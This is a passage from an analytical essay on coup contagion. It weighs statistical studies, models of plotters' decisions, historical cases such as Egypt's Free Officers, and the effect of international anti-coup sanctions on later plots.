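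Across all the models, 2.1 percent of the estimates were positive and statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Chance alone would produce a similar share. If coups abroad had no effect, on average 5 percent of estimates would still be significant in a two-sided test, and half of those, or 2.5 percent of the total, would be positive.

The 2.5 percent benchmark is only rough because the models overlap. All of them use the same 448 attempts, and many differ by a single control variable, so if coups had happened to fall close together by luck, a large share of the models would have shown it at once. If history could be rerun many times without contagion, an average of 2.5 percent of the models would be positive and significant, but most runs would produce almost none and a few would produce a great many. The gap between 2.1 and 2.5 percent is therefore meaningless, and the 1.2 million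 models provide far less evidence than 1.2 million independent tests would. They do show that the lack of a positive result doesn't depend on one convenient choice of controls or time window.

In the models that used trade weights, 80 percent of the estimates were positive, and about one in six were positive and significant. These models make up roughly a twelfth of the total but produced about two thirds of the positive and significant results. Without them, the share of estimates that are positive and significant falls from 2.1 to 0.7 percent.

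The trade result is still weak. Its average t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) was 0.94, and researchers usually want about 2. It was also the strongest result from seven measures. If the seven measures were independent and none had any effect, at least one would reach 0.94 by chance about three times in four. Trade weights were also the only measure that did not show protests spreading.

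### Why protests spread and coups did not

To check their method, Miller and colleagues ran the same kind of analysis on seven other political events, using five of the measures of closeness. If they had found no contagion anywhere, we would have learned little from the result for coups.

| Event | Evidence that it spreads between countries |
|---|---|
| Protests | Strong by every measure except trade weights |
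| Strikes | Strong among neighbours and with distance or trade weights, but divided within regions |
| Democratic transitions | Strong within regions, mixed through trade |
| Riots | Weak, with some sign of spreading by distance |
| Revolutions | Among neighbours only |
| Civil wars | Among neighbours and other nearby countries |
| Civil violence | None, and the estimates lean negative |

The strongest results were well above the usual threshold, with average t-values of 4.63 for strikes weighted by distance, 3.52 for protests within trade communities and 3.17 for democratic transitions within regions. Protests and strikes are far more frequent than coups, which makes their effects easier to detect. But democratic transitions are also rare, so rarity alone can't explain why the results for coups differ.

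The regional estimates for strikes depended heavily on how the models controlled for time. Half were significantly positive, but the half from models with a separate baseline for each year were negative. This suggests that worldwide events in particular years had made strikes look contagious in the other models.

None of the models controls for shocks that hit one region for a few years. Such a shock would raise the estimated spread of any type of event, so it may account for part of the apparent spread of protests. It can't explain why coups showed no positive effect, so the result for coups is more convincing than the contrast with protests alone would suggest.

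To explain the difference, Miller and colleagues consider the ways political events are thought to spread. Emulation happens when an action gains prestige abroad, as democracy did in much of the world. They argue that coups have never had that prestige and that officers seldom look up to neighbouring armies, which are often rivals. Protesters are usually amateurs who can learn tactics from a movement abroad, whereas officers already know how to use force, and their chances depend on loyalties inside their own army. A foreign uprising can also serve as a focal point, showing thousands of strangers when to act, but coup plotters are few and can simply talk to each other. Miller and colleagues also researched individual cases and found little sign that coup leaders coordinated or shared information with officers in nearby countries.

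The argument about learning is more convincing for technique than for consequences. A colonel in Niger doesn't need Mali's example to know to surround the television station, but he can't work out from Niger's history alone how foreign governments will treat a new junta in 2023. Miller and colleagues attribute such signals to a shared international environment rather than to true contagion. That is reasonable if foreign attitudes shifted for reasons unrelated to Mali's coup. But if officers in Niger rated their prospects higher because of how outsiders had treated Mali's junta, Mali's coup raised the probability of one in Niger, which is contagion in the sense that *p*₁ exceeds *p*₀.

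### A second extreme bounds analysis

Two years before that article appeared in print, Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État*, used the same method to find out which of the many proposed causes of coups remain associated with coups when the other variables in the model change. They tested 66 factors from 42 earlier studies on monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Every model included the seven most commonly used variables, among them income, growth and the time since the last coup, plus a changing group of the other factors. They ran more than three million regressions.

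One of the 66 factors was coups in nearby countries, measured as the number of coups per country in the same region in the previous year. Gassebner and colleagues count any attempt as a coup, so this number includes failed ones. They had a theoretical reason to expect an effect, because they think a nearby coup can serve as a focal point for a move against an unpopular government. Miller and colleagues doubt that nearby coups play this role.

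Each factor's score is the combined probability, across all the models, that its effect lies on one side of zero. A score of 0.5 means the effect is equally likely to be positive or negative, a score of 1 means its direction is certain, and a factor needs at least 0.9 to count as robust. Nearby coups scored 0.71 in models with regional baselines and 0.72 in models with a baseline for each country. The average estimate was positive in both sets but smaller than its standard error. Even so, individual estimates were statistically significant in 38 percent of the models in the first set and 35 percent in the second, so the result depended heavily on which other variables were included.

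Taken at face value, the average estimate means that one more coup in a region of 25 countries raises the monthly risk of a coup elsewhere in the region by about 0.03 percentage points. That is an increase of about 7 percent, since the usual risk is a little under half a percent a month. The estimate may be positive because of how the study controlled for time. Gassebner and colleagues gave each decade its own baseline, so a shock lasting two or three years could still make coups look contagious. Miller and colleagues used a baseline for each year in half of their models.

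Gassebner and colleagues stress that a factor can fail this test and still matter. Income per capita, which 33 of the 42 studies had used to explain coups, scored 0.70 with regional baselines, almost the same as nearby coups. If the low score for nearby coups proved that coups don't spread, the score for income would also prove that poverty doesn't matter.

The share of democracies in a country's region did pass, with scores of 0.90 and 0.91. Countries in regions with a larger share had fewer coups. Gassebner and colleagues suggest that democracies may deter coups by refusing to cooperate with governments formed by them. Regional conditions can therefore affect the risk of a coup even if coups themselves do not spread.

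### What the test could have missed

Some of the negative estimates in Miller and colleagues' study may be artifacts of its regional measure, which leaves out each country's own coups. This omission biases the estimates downwards, as it may have done in Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán's study of Latin America. Only half of Miller and colleagues' models control for a country's own recent coups. The true average effect could therefore be somewhat higher than estimated, perhaps zero or slightly positive.

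Miller and colleagues also checked whether the overall average hid contagion in particular periods or places, and found no significant contagion in any decade or region. They then tested whether contagion depended on seven features of the country at risk: the size of its military, military spending, military rule, a coup in the past five years, civil violence, democracy and income. None made a difference. This counts against the idea that coups, like conflict in Hill and Rothchild's study, spread mainly to countries with recent strife.

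But all seven describe the country that might catch the contagion, not the coup abroad. The study counts a junta that wins popularity and keeps its foreign aid the same as one that collapses under sanctions after a month. If the first kind encourages plotters and the second deters them, the two effects could cancel out. Good Authority objects that studies that ignore a coup's aftermath are unlikely to capture contagion, and allAfrica's *Coup Contagion* argues that plotters wait for clear signals that a coup is worth the risk. A proper test would have to score each coup by how its leaders fared. The study's longest window, ten years, is also too short to capture the slow imitation that followed Egypt's 1952 coup.

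The test can also miss contagion because its outcome variable counts only open attempts. Suppose a region normally has ten plots a year, and the police break up five. After a coup nearby, the number of plots rises to fifteen, but frightened governments watch their officers more closely and break up ten. Both years have five attempts, so the data show no change, even though the foreign coup inspired five new plots.

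Some evidence supports this pattern. Curtis Bell and Jonathan Powell, cited by Good Authority, found that arrests for coup plotting increase after recent coup attempts in neighbouring countries, although rulers may have invented some of those plots. Beardsley and Koga, in *The Spatial Dependence of Coups*, build their theory on the same idea, that governments and their challengers both react to coups next door. Miller and colleagues found that counterbalancing increased after regional coups, but this did not explain the study's results. The Foreign Policy Research Institute calls the quantitative evidence for contagion "consistently underwhelming" but thinks rulers' precautions may be hiding contagion. The statistics are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that coups abroad increase the number of attempts than against the claim that they encourage plotters.

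Finally, coups are rare enough that the test could miss a modest effect. Gassebner and colleagues list 7,899 country-years for Miller and colleagues' study, and about 5 percent of them had a coup attempt. One more successful coup in a region over two years might change the odds of an attempt in each of the region's other countries. With that much data, the estimate of this change would have a margin of error of about 9 percent either way, assuming the region has 25 countries and its number of successful coups varies only by chance.

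A 9 percent increase in risk would apply to 24 countries for two years after each successful coup. At a yearly risk of 5 percent, those countries would normally have 2.4 attempts, and the increase would add about 0.2. Even an estimate of exactly zero could therefore not rule out one additional attempt for every five successful coups. The estimates were mostly below zero, which lowers that upper limit, but they still do not rule out a few copied coups among many independent ones. The searches within single regions and decades use about a sixth of the data, so their margin of error is nearly two and a half times as wide.

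### Coups since 2010

Miller and colleagues' data end almost ten years before Mali's coup of August 2020, and Gassebner and colleagues' data end only a year after Miller's. Adding the recent coups to the same models would change little. Chin and Kirkpatrick count 355 coup attempts worldwide from 1958 to 1989, 82 from 1990 to 2001, 52 from 2002 to 2019 and 12 from 2020 to 2022. The latest wave would make up about 2 percent of the attempts, and the Cold War would still dominate the average. Researchers could instead test whether coups became contagious after 2020, but twelve attempts are too few for a precise answer.

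Osaki and Shoji (2025) reviewed the literature in *Media Reports of Coup d'etat and Democratic Attitude in Neighboring Countries*, found no empirical consensus on contagion, and called the evidence "mixed at best". They think part of the problem is that nobody has explained well why the estimated effects are so often absent or negative.

*The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, looks at the recent coups directly, without a regression. It attributes the six successful coups and three failed ones within twelve months to coincidence, arguing that countries already prone to coups happened to have them at the same time.

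By Chin and Kirkpatrick's count, Africa had 17 successful coups from 2002 to 2019, or about one a year, and then seven in the 28 months from August 2020. If coups had continued independently at the old rate, the chance of seven or more in 28 months would be about 1 percent. But people picked out this period after noticing the coups, and the chance of such a cluster at some point is higher. Even so, the risk probably rose after 2020, whether through contagion or a shared cause such as worsening insurgencies.

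The claim that the affected countries were already prone to coups has better support. Chin and Kirkpatrick found that 33 countries had experienced a coup attempt in the fifteen years before 2020. Seven of them had another between 2020 and 2022, compared with only two of the other 162 countries, Myanmar and São Tomé and Príncipe. A country's history therefore explains much of where the coups took place. It explains their timing less well, since most of those 33 countries had the same kind of history in 2018, when Africa had no coup attempts.

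## What officers learn from a coup abroad

A coup abroad could help explain the timing of the recent coups, but only if it changed some officer's mind. Officers may learn from it that a coup can succeed, or how to carry one out. They may admire its leader and want to do the same. They may also know the foreign plotters from a shared academy or a colonial army, and take more notice of a coup by people like themselves.

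### The plotter's choice

Suppose an officer puts his chance of success at *p*. If the coup succeeds he gains *G*, and if it fails he loses *L*, both compared with staying loyal. *G* can include power, money and whatever cause he believes in, while *L* can include prison, exile or death. On average, an attempt is worth making if

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

The right side of the second inequality is his threshold. If he has as much to gain as to lose, he needs a better than even chance. If the loss is three times the gain, he needs more than a 75 percent chance. A coup abroad can tempt him either by raising *p* or by lowering the threshold. The threshold falls, for instance, if foreign governments drop their sanctions on the new junta and *G* looks larger to him.

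How much *p* rises depends on how much the officer already knows. Suppose his country has had eight coup attempts, four of them successful, and he judges his chances from that record. He then hears of a successful coup in a similar country and counts it as a quarter of a successful attempt at home, because the army and the president there are different. His estimate rises from 4/8 to 4.25/8.25, or from 50.0 to 51.5 percent.

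A second officer lives in a country with almost no history of coups. He guesses that a coup would have a 25 percent chance of succeeding, but gives that guess only as much weight as two observed cases. The same foreign coup raises his estimate from 0.5/2, or 25 percent, to 0.75/2.25, or 33.3 percent.

| Officer's evidence from home | Estimate before | After one success abroad | After one failure abroad |
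|---|---|---|---|
| Eight attempts, half successful | 50.0% | 51.5% | 48.5% |
| A guess worth two cases | 25.0% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

Officers learn most from a foreign success when they have few precedents at home. The second officer's estimate rises more than five times as much as the first's, mainly because he has only two cases' worth of evidence of his own. If he had started at 50 percent with the same amount of evidence, his estimate would still have risen by 5.6 points.

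They may also be the officers least likely to act on it. With a 25 percent chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile only if the gain is more than three times the loss, and at 33.3 percent the gain must still be more than twice the loss. An officer who expects to be executed if he fails will probably not attempt a coup at either probability.

Failures abroad should have the opposite effect. The political scientist Salah Ben Hammou told ADF Magazine that others are less likely to follow when a coup fails and the plotters face harsh consequences. In the example, the second officer's estimate rises 8.3 points after each foreign success and falls 2.8 after each failure. He expected one foreign attempt in four to succeed, and at that rate the changes cancel out. His estimate rises steadily only if foreign coups succeed more often than that, so a wave that began through this kind of learning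 would need a run of unexpected successes.

Neither prediction has much statistical support. In Miller and colleagues' study, failed coups abroad made almost no difference, and the effect of successful ones did not depend on whether a country had experienced a coup in the past five years. This measure of precedent is crude because it groups a country whose last coup was eight years ago with one that has never had a coup.

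### Why soldiers watch one another

The example treats *p* as something an officer can estimate from past results. But a coup's success also depends on what other soldiers do once it starts, and they are trying to guess what everyone else will do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh built his theory of coups on this problem. His book *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000.

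When a coup begins, most of the army is not in the plot, and each commander has to decide whether to join, resist or wait. According to a review in War on the Rocks, Singh tested whether the stronger force wins, as in a battle, or the side with more supporters, as in an election, and found that neither idea explained the outcomes well. Most of the officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They chose the side more likely to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers.

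Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each player does best by doing what the others do. In Democracy Paradox's interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion*, Singh added that officers also fear dragging their country into a civil war. Spain's civil war began in 1936 with a coup that the plotters could not complete and the government could not defeat. Some officers therefore back the side that seems to be winning, even when they would prefer the other.

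Plotters exploit this by trying to make their victory look certain. They seize the broadcasting station early because a broadcast reaches every unit at once, and each commander knows that the others have heard it too. This is called common knowledge, and Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces Singh's use of the idea to the political scientist Michael Chwe. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that the theory also explains why coups involve so little bloodshed, since officers told Singh they would not sacrifice their men to a lost cause. Singh also uses the theory to explain the failed Soviet coup of 1991.

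Some of Singh's evidence has other explanations. Australian Outlook, which praises the book, points out that higher rank may also bring more hard power. If generals succeed more often than captains, the reason may be either that they are better at shaping expectations or that they command more troops.

If Singh is broadly right, a small change in expectations can have a large effect. Suppose ten commanders will each join a coup once a certain number of others have joined. The first needs no others, the second needs one and the third needs two. The fourth and fifth each need four, and the remaining five need five, six, seven, eight and nine respectively. The first three join, but nobody is willing to be fourth, so the coup collapses. If a successful coup abroad makes the fourth commander slightly bolder, so that he needs only three others, he joins, followed by the fifth, the sixth and eventually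 all ten.

A foreign coup could provide this kind of push, because everyone in the barracks hears about it and knows that the others have too. But it is weak evidence of what commanders want to know, which is how soldiers in their own army will behave. A failed attempt at home is much better evidence. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) presents a formal model in which officers want to join a coup only if others do. Once a regime has survived an attempt, all the officers know that it is fairly strong. They may then refrain from another coup however unhappy they become, because each expects nobody else to rebel. A coup abroad would change that expectation only if it convinced officers that their own regime was weaker than its record suggested.

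### What West African plotters remembered

In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, Singh reports that officers who had plotted and attempted coups in West Africa told him they knew about coups in other countries but did not consider them relevant. Their calculations concerned domestic matters, above all the military.

He also argues that the countries with coup attempts in 2021 and early 2022 had so many precedents that nobody there needed a foreign one. He counts sixteen attempts since independence in Sudan, nine each in Burkina Faso and Guinea-Bissau, and eight in Mali. By the arithmetic above, one more foreign success would raise a 50 percent estimate by no more than about 1.5 points in any of these countries. Nina Wilén also stresses domestic history in *Contagious Coups In Africa?* (2024), which discusses how coups spread within states.

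Singh's interviews deserve some weight. He told Democracy Paradox that he talked to people for around six hours and then interviewed others who knew them. Most people then thought the era of coups was over, so he could present his questions as historical, and the officers probably had less reason to be guarded. Several participants can also confirm or deny whether plotters discussed a foreign coup at their meetings, which is a fairly factual question.

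But Singh has doubts about plotters' accounts of their motives. Some convincingly described their coup as a response to an elected leader who had become less democratic. He then discovered that they had begun plotting, or at least considering a coup, years earlier, when the situation was very different. He could not tell whether they were insincere or their motives had changed. If officers can revise their reasons for a coup, they can also forget or play down its foreign inspiration. They have a motive to play it down, because a soldier who claims to have rescued his country will not want to admit that he got the idea from a neighboring army.

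Coups abroad may also influence an officer without his knowing it. If soldiers have overthrown several governments in the region, a coup may seem a normal option to him before he starts planning, and he will then plan it entirely around local barracks and commanders. His account of the planning would be accurate but would leave out the influence of the earlier coups. Singh concedes that it is difficult to tell from the outside whether officers learned from or emulated coups abroad.

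*Seizing Power* examines Ghana's multiple coups, and officers there already had domestic examples to learn from. Even if every officer interviewed told the truth, we can learn little from their answers about officers who had no such examples. Those earlier plotters were also not serving officers deciding what to do during the coups of 2020 to 2023. Letters, diaries or planning documents from before a coup would be better evidence than any recollection.

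### First coups in the 1960s

In the 1960s, many African officers belonged to new armies in new states and had few or no earlier coups at home to learn from, so this is when they should have learned the most from successful coups abroad. Miller and colleagues count five coups in sub-Saharan Africa in the first two months of 1966. These included Nigeria's in January and Ghana's in February, the first successful coup in each country.

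Ruth First thought that Nigeria's coup had made Ghana's inevitable. In a 1970 passage quoted by Good Authority, she wrote that soldiers may do tomorrow what "their confreres next door" do today. The Foreign Policy Research Institute cites a similar claim that General Christophe Soglo's coup in Benin "probably affirmed the resolution of Nigerian officers next door."

That wording implies that the Nigerian officers had already decided to act. A month is also a short time to plan and carry out a coup, so Ghana's plotters had probably begun before they heard the news from Nigeria. In both cases, the foreign coup may have given existing plotters confidence or led them to act sooner. If it only moved a coup from April to February, it did not make a coup that year any more likely, though such shifts would still make coups cluster in time.

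The wider record is also inconclusive. About 38 percent of African countries had their first coup attempt within a year of a neighbour's coup, which is close to what chance would produce, according to the rough estimate given earlier. Officers have the least evidence from their own country before a first attempt, so if they learned a lot from coups abroad, that share should be well above chance.

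According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, some observers think that the plotters of Gabon's 1964 coup expected the same acceptance that an earlier coup in the neighbouring Republic of Congo had received. But France intervened and put President Léon M'ba back in power. If this account is right, the Congolese coup encouraged the attempt in Gabon by making the plotters too optimistic. The institute adds that the French intervention purportedly deterred later coups in Gabon and elsewhere in French-speaking Africa, so this case may involve both encouragement and deterrence.

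### Old comrades

Although Ghana and Nigeria do not border each other, their armies had a common origin. First and Kamanu both thought that ties between officers of such armies helped coups spread, and Kamanu wrote of an "esprit de corps" among military elites, as Good Authority reports.

The argument is plausible because officers know how able a former classmate is and what kind of army he commands, so they can judge his coup better than a stranger's. In the earlier example, a foreign success counted as a quarter of one at home. If the second officer counts a classmate's coup as half of one at home, his estimate rises from 25 to 40 percent instead of 33.3. Personal ties could therefore make a coup persuasive to a few people and irrelevant to everyone else, and data on whole countries would barely show the effect.

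Shared training can also lead officers to stage coups independently. Two cadets who absorb the same contempt for politicians may both overthrow governments ten years later without either following the other's example. To separate the influence of a classmate's coup from the effect of shared training, a researcher would have to show that officers became more likely to act after a classmate's coup than officers with the same training whose classmates had stayed loyal, which no study cited here has done.

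The closest available evidence is indirect, and it offers little support for the idea that officers learn from coups abroad. Miller and colleagues found no contagion between allies or between countries with the same official language, and their case research found little contact between plotters and officers in nearby countries.

Many recent coup leaders had attended American military courses or exercises, but *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* reports that studies of the full range of American training have found no statistical link between the amount of training and the likelihood of a coup attempt. American programmes taught 2.4 million foreign soldiers between 1999 and 2016, so some future coup leaders were bound to be among them. This evidence weakens the claim that foreign courses produce coups, but it does not settle whether the officers who attended them later influenced each other.

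Sometimes plotters are tied to a foreign sponsor instead of a comrade. According to Good Authority, Libya's ruler Muammar Gaddafi was rumoured to have promoted dozens of coup plots. If such help made a coup more likely, and the sponsor held power only because of an earlier coup, that would be contagion without a demonstration effect.

### Lessons in technique

Egypt's Gamal Abdel Nasser, whom many later coup leaders copied, studied foreign coups himself. *Coups, Coup-Proofing and Regime Formation in Egypt and Syria* cites Ahmad Hamrush's history of the Free Officers regime, which suggests that Nasser was obsessed with the fate of Husni al-Za'im and Sami al-Hinnawi, who each seized power in Syria in 1949 and lost it to other officers before the end of the year.

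Nasser could learn more from their careers about keeping power than about taking it. Ben Hammou wrote in July 2025 that coup contagion still spreads strategies for consolidating power, as well as coups themselves. If officers can see in advance how others have held on to power, they may expect to rule for years instead of weeks, which raises *G* and lowers the threshold for an attempt. A strategy that a junta learns only after its own coup can't have caused that coup.

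Officers are less likely to learn techniques for seizing power, since they already know how to use force. Even Powell and Ben Hammou, who believe in contagion, doubted in Good Authority that the plotters of 2021 were learning tactics from one another. If tactics mattered most, plotters should also learn from failed coups, since they could study the mistakes and try again with better odds. There is no sign of this in the statistics.

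### Rawlings and Sankara

Unlike either kind of learning, admiration can change what an officer wants as well as what he thinks possible. A frequent example is Jerry Rawlings, the flight lieutenant who took power in Ghana in 1981. According to Good Authority, some experts credit him with inspiring a series of "coups from below", in which junior ranks seize power. The most famous brought Captain Thomas Sankara to power in neighbouring Burkina Faso in 1983.

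Ghana and Burkina Faso share a border and their coups were less than two years apart, so the pair would count as evidence of contagion in most statistical tests. But Burkina Faso, then called Upper Volta, had already had coups in 1980 and 1982, so Sankara's supporters did not need Ghana's example to know that the government could fall. If Rawlings influenced them, it was probably by suggesting what a young officer might do with power.

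Rawlings still had admirers forty years later. When Colonel Mamady Doumbouya overthrew Guinea's president in 2021, he quoted Rawlings's statement that when elites crush the people, "it is up to the army to give the people their freedom," according to Azumah's *It lies with politicians to stop coups not soldiers but how*. The quotation shows that Doumbouya thought Rawlings's name would help him with his audience. But a man who has just seized power needs a justification, and he can borrow a hero's words even if the hero did not influence his decision.

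### The Free Officers

The Egyptian coup of 1952 is the best historical example of a coup that officers abroad admired. Early on 23 July, a small group of junior officers under Lieutenant Colonel Nasser, who called themselves the Free Officers, seized key installations in Cairo and arrested much of Egypt's military leadership. *Purging to Transform the Post-Colonial State* (Ketchley and Wenig, 2023) traces the careers of 674 senior officials to find out whom the new rulers dismissed. It also shows that little of the later revolutionary programme existed on the day of the coup.

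The officers promised to carry out political and social reforms and then return to barracks. They had not decided what to do with King Farouk, although they had often denounced him. The leaders held such different views that, by some accounts, they deliberately avoided planning for fear of splitting the group. They asked a former prime minister to form a civilian cabinet, and they set up their own Revolutionary Command Council to oversee it.

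The prime minister, a wealthy landowner, lasted less than two months because he resisted land reform. General Muhammad Nagib, the officers' nominal leader, replaced him. The council then limited land ownership to just over 200 acres per owner and redistributed the excess to landless farmers. It abolished aristocratic titles, took over the royal family's property and purged the state of officials close to the king. Foreign officers who heard the news in July 1952 learned that an army could overthrow a monarchy, but they couldn't see until later what such a coup might achieve.

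Nasser's reputation grew with his opposition to colonial rule. In 1956 he nationalised the Suez Canal, and Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt, but international pressure forced them to withdraw. In allAfrica, Ben Hammou and Powell argue that his rise as a revolutionary icon made a military takeover seem more worthwhile across the region, and that plots against the Arab monarchies then multiplied.

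Officers who also called themselves Free Officers overthrew Iraq's monarchy in 1958. Nasserist officers overthrew Yemen's ruling imam in 1962. Soldiers took power in Sudan in May 1969, and Gaddafi and Libya's Free Officers deposed King Idris that September.

| Coup | Years after Egypt's coup | Years after Suez |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1958 | 6 | 2 |
| Yemen, 1962 | 10 | 6 |
| Sudan, 1969 | 17 | 13 |
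| Libya, 1969 | 17 | 13 |

The resemblances between these coups are hard to explain as coincidence. The plotters in Iraq and Libya took the Egyptian group's name, and officers in several countries adopted similar aims. Ketchley and Wenig observe that most coups in the Middle East and North Africa have not attempted a revolutionary transformation of society. The exceptions include the coups in Egypt, Iraq, Sudan and Libya, as well as Syria's in 1963 and Algeria's in 1965. Ketchley and Wenig call the Free Officers' model an early exemplar for copycat coups, but they cite earlier work by Ben Hammou and Powell for this, along with a 1974 study by William Thompson, so their judgement does not independently confirm Ben Hammou and Powell's.

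Officers can also copy the name and programme of a foreign coup without copying the decision to act. Iraq's army had carried out coups in 1936 and 1941, long before Nasser was famous. Iraqi officers who already wanted to overthrow the king could have called themselves Free Officers because the label was popular. In that case, Egypt's example shaped the kind of coup Iraq had without making a coup more likely. The monarchies of Egypt, Iraq and Libya also had similar weaknesses, since each depended on British support that nationalist junior officers resented.

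### Why the copies came late

Ben Hammou and Powell argue in allAfrica that would-be imitators watch a foreign coup and wait, acting only when the rewards seem worth the risk and they are able to carry out a coup themselves. The full argument is in their paper *Following the Free Officers*, which Ben Hammou announced in November 2025 as forthcoming in *International Studies Review*.

Nasser's fame raised *G*, the prize in the plotter's choice. Suppose the first officer, with his 50 percent chance of success, has as much to lose as to gain, so that his threshold is also 50 percent. If Nasser's example makes the prize look one and a half times as large, the threshold falls to 40 percent. The officer would have to hear of eight successful coups abroad to raise his estimated chance of success by the same ten points. A single admired leader could therefore have more influence than a series of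 coups whose leaders nobody wanted to imitate.

Officers must also be able to carry out a coup, which explains why some imitators never got their chance. The authorities in Jordan and Saudi Arabia uncovered several conspiracies between 1955 and 1969. The earliest came before the Suez crisis, so if they were imitations, Nasser's appeal must already have been growing.

Ben Hammou and Powell's objection to short time windows is a fair criticism of many statistical tests, but Miller and colleagues also tried windows of five and ten years. A ten-year window is long enough to link Egypt's 1952 coup to Iraq's in 1958, and just long enough to link it to Yemen's in 1962 if the window ends with the previous calendar year. It is too short to link Egypt's coup to the later ones in Sudan and Libya. If coups regularly inspired others after five or six years, the longer windows should have captured at least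 some of the effect, but the estimates still tended to be negative.

However, even a long window gives Nasser's coup no more weight than any other and starts counting on the day he seized power. If his example became attractive only in 1956, a count starting then would put Iraq's coup, two years later, well inside the usual three-year window. A short-window test based on borders would also count Libya's coup as exposed, but because of Sudan's coup just over three months earlier rather than Egypt's.

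Moving the starting date from 1952 to 1956 improves the fit, but researchers chose Suez already knowing what had happened in Iraq. The whole argument is weak because it can be adjusted after the fact in this way. If no coup follows a famous one, defenders of the argument can say that the rewards were still too low or that the plotters lacked the ability. If one follows seventeen years later, they can say that both conditions had finally been met. To make the claim testable, researchers would have to measure a coup leader's standing abroad before any imitators appear, for example through foreign press coverage or the audience for his broadcasts. They could then compare countries with similar armies and coup histories to see whether plots and attempts increased more where the leader was popular.

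## How the treatment of new juntas affects the next plot

Each coup shows other officers how foreign governments treat a leader who takes power by force. They may close their borders with his country and freeze its assets, or they may criticize him for a few weeks and then invite him to a summit. In allAfrica, Ben Hammou and Powell argue that this response partly determines whether coups spread. On their view, the lack of punishment for Mali's coups could have encouraged officers in Niger more than the coups' success did.

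### What a penalty changes

Foreign sanctions fall on plotters who win, so they lower *G*, the gain from a successful coup. They hardly affect *L*, the plotter's loss if he fails, because he faces prison or death at home whatever other governments do. The lowest chance of success at which a coup is worth attempting is *L*/(*G* + *L*). This threshold is 50 percent when *G* and *L* are equal, and it rises to 67 percent if sanctions halve *G*.

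That is the threshold for an officer who is certain that sanctions will follow. If he has doubts, he will discount them:

| Chance he gives to sanctions | Expected gain | Chance of success he needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 63% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 57% |
| 20% | 0.90 | 53% |
| 0% | 1.00 | 50% |

An officer who puts his chance of success at 60 percent will stay loyal if he thinks sanctions are 80 percent likely, but not if he thinks they are 50 percent likely. Seeing a few juntas escape punishment could therefore lead him to attempt a coup, even if sanctions are as harsh as ever when they are imposed.

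Foreign troops affect *p* instead. If the same officer expects outside forces to defeat one in three of the coups that would otherwise succeed, his chance of success falls from 60 to 40 percent, and the attempt is no longer worth making even without sanctions.

### How coups came to carry a price

During the Cold War, other governments generally treated whoever controlled the capital as legitimate, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, so officers planning a coup had little to fear from abroad. Singh reports in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* that fewer than 30 percent of coups between 1975 and 1989 drew any condemnation from Western governments or the international organisations close to them. By 1990 most did, and between 2005 and 2009 all did. Scholars use the term "anti-coup norm" for the new expectation that other states will condemn coups and punish the people who stage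 them.

The United States wrote a penalty for coups into law in 1985, when Congress barred aid to El Salvador if the army removed its president. A year later Congress extended the rule to every country. The provision, now known as Section 7008, cuts off broad categories of economic and security aid after a military coup against a "duly elected" leader. The United Nations went further in 1994, when the Security Council authorised "all necessary means" to remove Haiti's junta. That pressure helped return the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, to office.

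The World Peace Foundation's *Unconstitutional Changes of Government* (2016) traces Africa's norm against coups to 1997, when ministers of the Organisation of African Unity proposed measures to restore constitutional order after a coup in Sierra Leone. In July 2000 the organisation adopted the Lomé Declaration, which banned coups and provided for sanctions against the resulting governments. Its successor, the African Union, kept the policy and made suspending a country's membership the standard response. Its rules also bar coup leaders from standing in the elections that follow.

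### Whether penalties reduced coups

Coups became rarer in Africa after the Lomé Declaration. *The African Union as a norm entrepreneur on military coups d'état* (2014) counts 88 successful coups on the continent from 1952 to 2012, with 63 before 1990 and 10 after the declaration, which leaves 15 for the decade in between. The rate was therefore about 1.7 a year before 1990, 1.4 a year in the 1990s and 0.8 a year after the declaration. It fell more after the declaration than after the end of the Cold War.

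Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016), in *Combating Coups D’État In Africa, 1950–2014*, reached a similar conclusion using statistical models. They found a decline in coups under the African Union that was larger than the effect of the end of the Cold War. The decline was no weaker in countries where the African Union should have had little leverage, which is surprising if officers were responding to the size of the penalty. They may have been responding to the stigma instead, or something else may have been reducing coups across the continent.

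The pattern outside Africa also suggests that the decline in coup attempts has other causes. Singh notes that Asia and the Middle East now go years without an attempt, although their main regional bodies, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the Gulf Cooperation Council, never adopted the anti-coup norm. He still credits the threat of sanctions with part of the worldwide decline, from about nine attempts a year during the Cold War to 3.7 a year since. He considers the threat especially effective when the criticism comes from a major power, a trading partner or an ally. But one of the two studies he cites for this is Powell, Lasley and Schiel's, so his judgement is not independent of theirs.

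Coup leaders' public statements are a more direct sign that they think about foreign opinion. Singh cites research that found successful plotters since the Cold War have been three times more likely than their Cold War predecessors to deny that they carried out a coup, twice as likely to justify it in terms of democratic values, and 45 percent more likely to promise to hold power only temporarily. Officers give up nothing by making such statements, so the statements show that they hoped to avoid penalties, not that the fear of penalties stopped anyone.

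By September 2017, Africa had gone two years without a coup attempt (Schiel and Powell, *Silent Guns*, 2017). According to ACCORD, this was the continent's longest stretch without coups since decolonisation. It ended that November with a coup in Zimbabwe.

### Coups that went unpunished

Even at its strongest, the norm had exceptions. Egypt's army overthrew President Mohamed Morsi in 2013, and the African Union suspended the country. But the State Department declined to call it a coup, and Congress added language to the 2014 budget so that aid could continue. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates pledged $12 billion to the new government within a week of Morsi's overthrow.

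In 2017, Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe, who had ruled for 37 years. allAfrica reports that Major General Sibusiso Moyo denied on television that the military had taken over. The African Union did not suspend Zimbabwe. It also did not immediately suspend Sudan in April 2019, when the army removed Omar al-Bashir after months of protest. In both countries, the fall of a long-serving dictator raised hopes of something better.

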